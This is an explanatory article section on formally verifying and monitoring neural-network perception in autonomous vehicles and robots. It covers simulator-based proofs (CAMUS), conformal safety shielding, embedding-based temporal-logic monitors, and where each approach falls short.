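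Suppose a simulator draws two-pixel pictures. A pedestrian at position s, between 0 and 1, gives the left pixel the brightness 1 − s and the right pixel the brightness s. The car must brake if s is at least 0.6, and its network brakes if the right pixel is brighter than the left by more than 0.1. The difference in brightness is s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1, which is at least 0.2 whenever s is at least 0.6, so the car always brakes when it must. The proof need not cover pictures the simulator cannot draw, such as one with two black pixels.

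CAMUS also suggests dividing the network into a perception part, p, and a reasoning part, r. The perception part must recover the description of the scene from the picture:

for all s in S, ‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε

The reasoning part, r, then works with meaningful quantities, as the ACAS Xu networks do. If traffic law changes, developers only need to re-prove the properties of r. Girard-Satabin and colleagues acknowledge that a single network trained for the whole task can be more efficient, but consider the restriction acceptable for the sake of safety.

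The perception part may ignore irrelevant parameters, such as decoration. The position of a pedestrian hidden behind a lorry is relevant, but no network can recover it from the picture, so the property needs an exception. This is easy to write with a simulator, which draws the pedestrian and can therefore count the pixels the pedestrian occupies. An engineer could limit the property to pedestrians who occupy at least 200 pixels. This defines "visible" exactly, though a person still has to choose the number.

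### What the CAMUS experiment verified

The experiment is far simpler than driving on a real road. The simulator is a short Python script that draws the black-and-white pictures, with white pixels as obstacles. The network must react to every obstacle in the bottom half of the picture, and must not react when there is no obstacle there. If both properties hold, the network responds correctly to every picture the script can draw.

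In the abstract of their 2019 preprint, Girard-Satabin and colleagues write that they formally verified this network, but in the experiments section they only promise results for later versions. A project page, LRI's *Formal proofs of neural networks trained with simulators*, lists proofs for pictures of 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 pixels. There are only 512 black-and-white pictures of the smallest size and about 34 million of the middle size, so a computer could test them all. Testing the roughly 563 trillion pictures of the largest size would take almost 18 years at a million per second, so a proof is useful there. The windscreen camera in the driving study produced pictures with 230,400 pixels.

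The experiment also leaves out the most difficult part of the proposal, translating the simulator into formulas that a verifier can handle. Instead of encoding the script, the query only requires every pixel to be 0 or 1, which happens to describe everything the script can draw. A realistic driving simulator has no such shortcut. Its descriptions can have thousands or even millions of variables, and its treatment of light, surfaces and hidden objects would have to be translated too. The preprint leaves this to future work. CEA List's *Trusted AI new advances in the formal validation of neural networks* (2020), a summary from the French institute involved in the project, likewise describes a test on a small, purpose-built simulator and gives a full-scale system as the next step.

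### Allowing only actions that are safe for every likely position

Engineers can also check a system while it is running. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) combines shielding with conformal prediction to do this. A shield is a program that blocks actions whose risk is too high. Conformal prediction turns a network's single answer into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability.

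Suppose a network estimates a vehicle's position from a picture and gives each possible position a probability. To choose the cut-off for including a position in the set, engineers run the network on 99 labelled pictures and note the probability it gives the true position in each. If they want the set to contain the true position 95% of the time, they take the fifth-lowest of these probabilities, say 0.08. For a new picture, the set then contains every position with a probability of at least 0.08. If the network gives "centre" 0.70, "slightly left" 0.25 and "slightly right" 0.04, the set contains the first two. The 95% applies only if new pictures come from the same source as the 99.

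The shield allows an action only if it is safe enough for every position in the set. A vehicle at the left edge of a taxiway pointing left must turn right, while one at the right edge pointing right must turn left. If a picture is consistent with both positions, the shield allows no action, and the vehicle could then stop or call a human operator.

Scarbro and colleagues tested this on a simulated wheeled robot that stands in for an aircraft and must follow the centre line of a taxiway. They took 5,500 pictures at random positions and used 15% of them to set the cut-off. The network distinguishes five positions and three directions, or 15 combinations. The robot can go straight, left or right, and there is a 10% chance that it does not follow its command. It fails if it leaves the taxiway or turns too far.

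They replaced the camera and the network with a table that estimates how often each set of answers occurs for each true position, based on counts from the test pictures. A model checker, a program that does exact probability calculations, then used these estimates to compute the chance of failing, getting stuck or finishing for runs of up to 30 steps.

They tried sets designed to contain the right answer 95%, 99% and 99.5% of the time. Higher percentages made failures rarer but the sets larger, so the robot got stuck more often. At 95%, it rarely got stuck and finished more runs than a robot whose shield relied on the network's single best answer, but at 99% and 99.5% it finished fewer.

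The guarantee is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Scarbro and colleagues want to show that an action the shield allows is very likely to be safe enough, but they leave this to future work. The 95% comes from pictures taken at random positions, and a robot with a shield doesn't visit positions at random. The chance of an error also grows over time. If each set is right with 95% probability, independently of the others, all 30 are right only 21% of the time.

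They do prove a limit for a robot that always knows its position and never gets stuck. If the shield allows actions with a risk of up to λ, the chance of failing within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

The strictest shield in the experiments has a λ of 0.1, which limits the risk over 30 steps to 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. The real risk may be much lower, but a proven limit this high is of little practical use.

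### Reference pictures in place of definitions

A shield of this kind needs a fixed list of states, which is hard to write for a robot arm that handles many objects. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list with reference pictures. An engineer chooses pictures that show, for example, an object the gripper has not grasped. An existing network turns these and the current camera picture into vectors. The condition "not grasped" is true if the camera picture's vector is close enough to one of the reference vectors. Temporal logic combines such conditions into rules.

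In their example, four consecutive pictures have distances of 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427 from the nearest reference, and the threshold is 0.409. The rule "always not grasped" holds for the first three pictures and fails at the fourth, where the gripper has grasped the object.

One way to choose the threshold is to find the value that best matches labelled recordings. Another is conformal prediction, in which a program finds the largest distance in each recording at which the condition was really true. With 19 recordings and a permitted error of 10%, the threshold is the 18th-smallest of these distances. The monitor then has at least a 90% probability of recognising every moment at which the condition is true in a new recording of the same kind.

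Kapoor and colleagues first tested the method on 100 drives of a simulated car whose true position they knew. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which accounts for both missed events and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect monitor. For rules about reaching a goal or avoiding a place, the scores were between 0.80 and 0.85. With the conformal threshold, the monitor detected 93% of the moments when the car was at the goal, up from 83%, but the share of its reports that were correct fell from 87% to 79%.

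On three simulated tasks for robot arms, the method averaged 0.817, compared with 0.790 for the best earlier method. Scores ranged from 0.593 for sorting blocks to 0.961 for moving an object past a wall. On five recordings of real robots, the method scored 0.813 and Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, scored 0.390. The version of Qwen2-VL tested has only 2 billion parameters, so the comparison is weak evidence about larger models. The method identified the right order of steps in four of the five recordings. In the fifth, different steps had similar vectors.

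These results are good enough for an alarm that a person can check, but they are not proofs. The meaning of "not grasped" comes from the chosen pictures and from a network trained for other purposes. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot fully interpret such conditions. A change in lighting might move a vector further than a closing gripper does, and no one could tell this from the rule.

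### Where the simulated world ends

Even a complete CAMUS proof would cover only pictures that the simulator can produce. If every simulated pedestrian walks upright, the proof does not cover a person in a wheelchair. Girard-Satabin and colleagues therefore require simulated pictures to be realistic and varied enough, but neither condition has a formal definition. They also suggest proving the same property for several simulators, which would help only if the simulators omit different things.

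The simulator must also define how other people behave. In 2016, Seshia and colleagues doubted that anyone could list all the relevant variables for city traffic at rush hour. If the simulator allows every conceivable behaviour, including another car swerving to within half a metre at any moment, no moving vehicle can satisfy the braking rule, and the verifier will report violations that nobody could prevent. But excluding too much behaviour leaves real dangers out of the proof. Engineers therefore still face the problem of describing realistic inputs, although they can now discuss it in terms of speeds and distances.

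They suggest that the vehicle should check the proof's assumptions as it drives. If the proof assumes that no other car brakes harder than a certain limit, the sensors can detect one that does. This works only for assumptions about things the sensors measure reliably. The assumption that the network detects every pedestrian is much harder to check on the road.

### From the vehicle back to the network

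When a vehicle breaks the braking rule, developers still have to find out which part to change, because the rule does not specify one. They could retrain the network, fit better brakes or make the car drive more slowly.

With the brakes and speed from the earlier example, the network has to report a stationary obstacle by the time it is 18.75 + 1 = 19.75 metres away. At 36 kilometres per hour, about 9.3 metres would be enough. This requirement is useful, but like the rule about a vehicle in the same lane, nobody can write it in terms of pixels.

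The crosswind example written in Vehicle avoided this problem because its network received the car's distance from the centre line directly. For camera systems, Seshia and colleagues describe ways to derive limits on the network's inputs from the system rule. They stress that these limits only narrow the search for counterexamples and do not specify the network. Without separate specifications for the parts, a verifier has to analyse the whole system at once, which is impractical for large systems.

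### A photo tagger has no brakes

This approach depends on a measurable result, such as the distance between a car and an obstacle. In their survey, Seshia and colleagues also describe a network that decides on loan applications, and note that this network is the whole system. There is no surrounding system in which a wrong decision would cause something a simulator could detect, such as a collision.

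The same is true of a program that labels holiday photographs. Calling a wolf a dog may be harmless in a private album but dangerous in a guide for hikers. A rule for the program and its user as one system would have to describe what the user believes and does.

A chatbot that only writes text is in a similar position. If a chatbot can also make payments, a developer can require that it never transfer more than 100 euros without confirmation, and ordinary code can enforce this. The rule limits the chatbot's payments but doesn't specify what a correct answer to a medical question would be.
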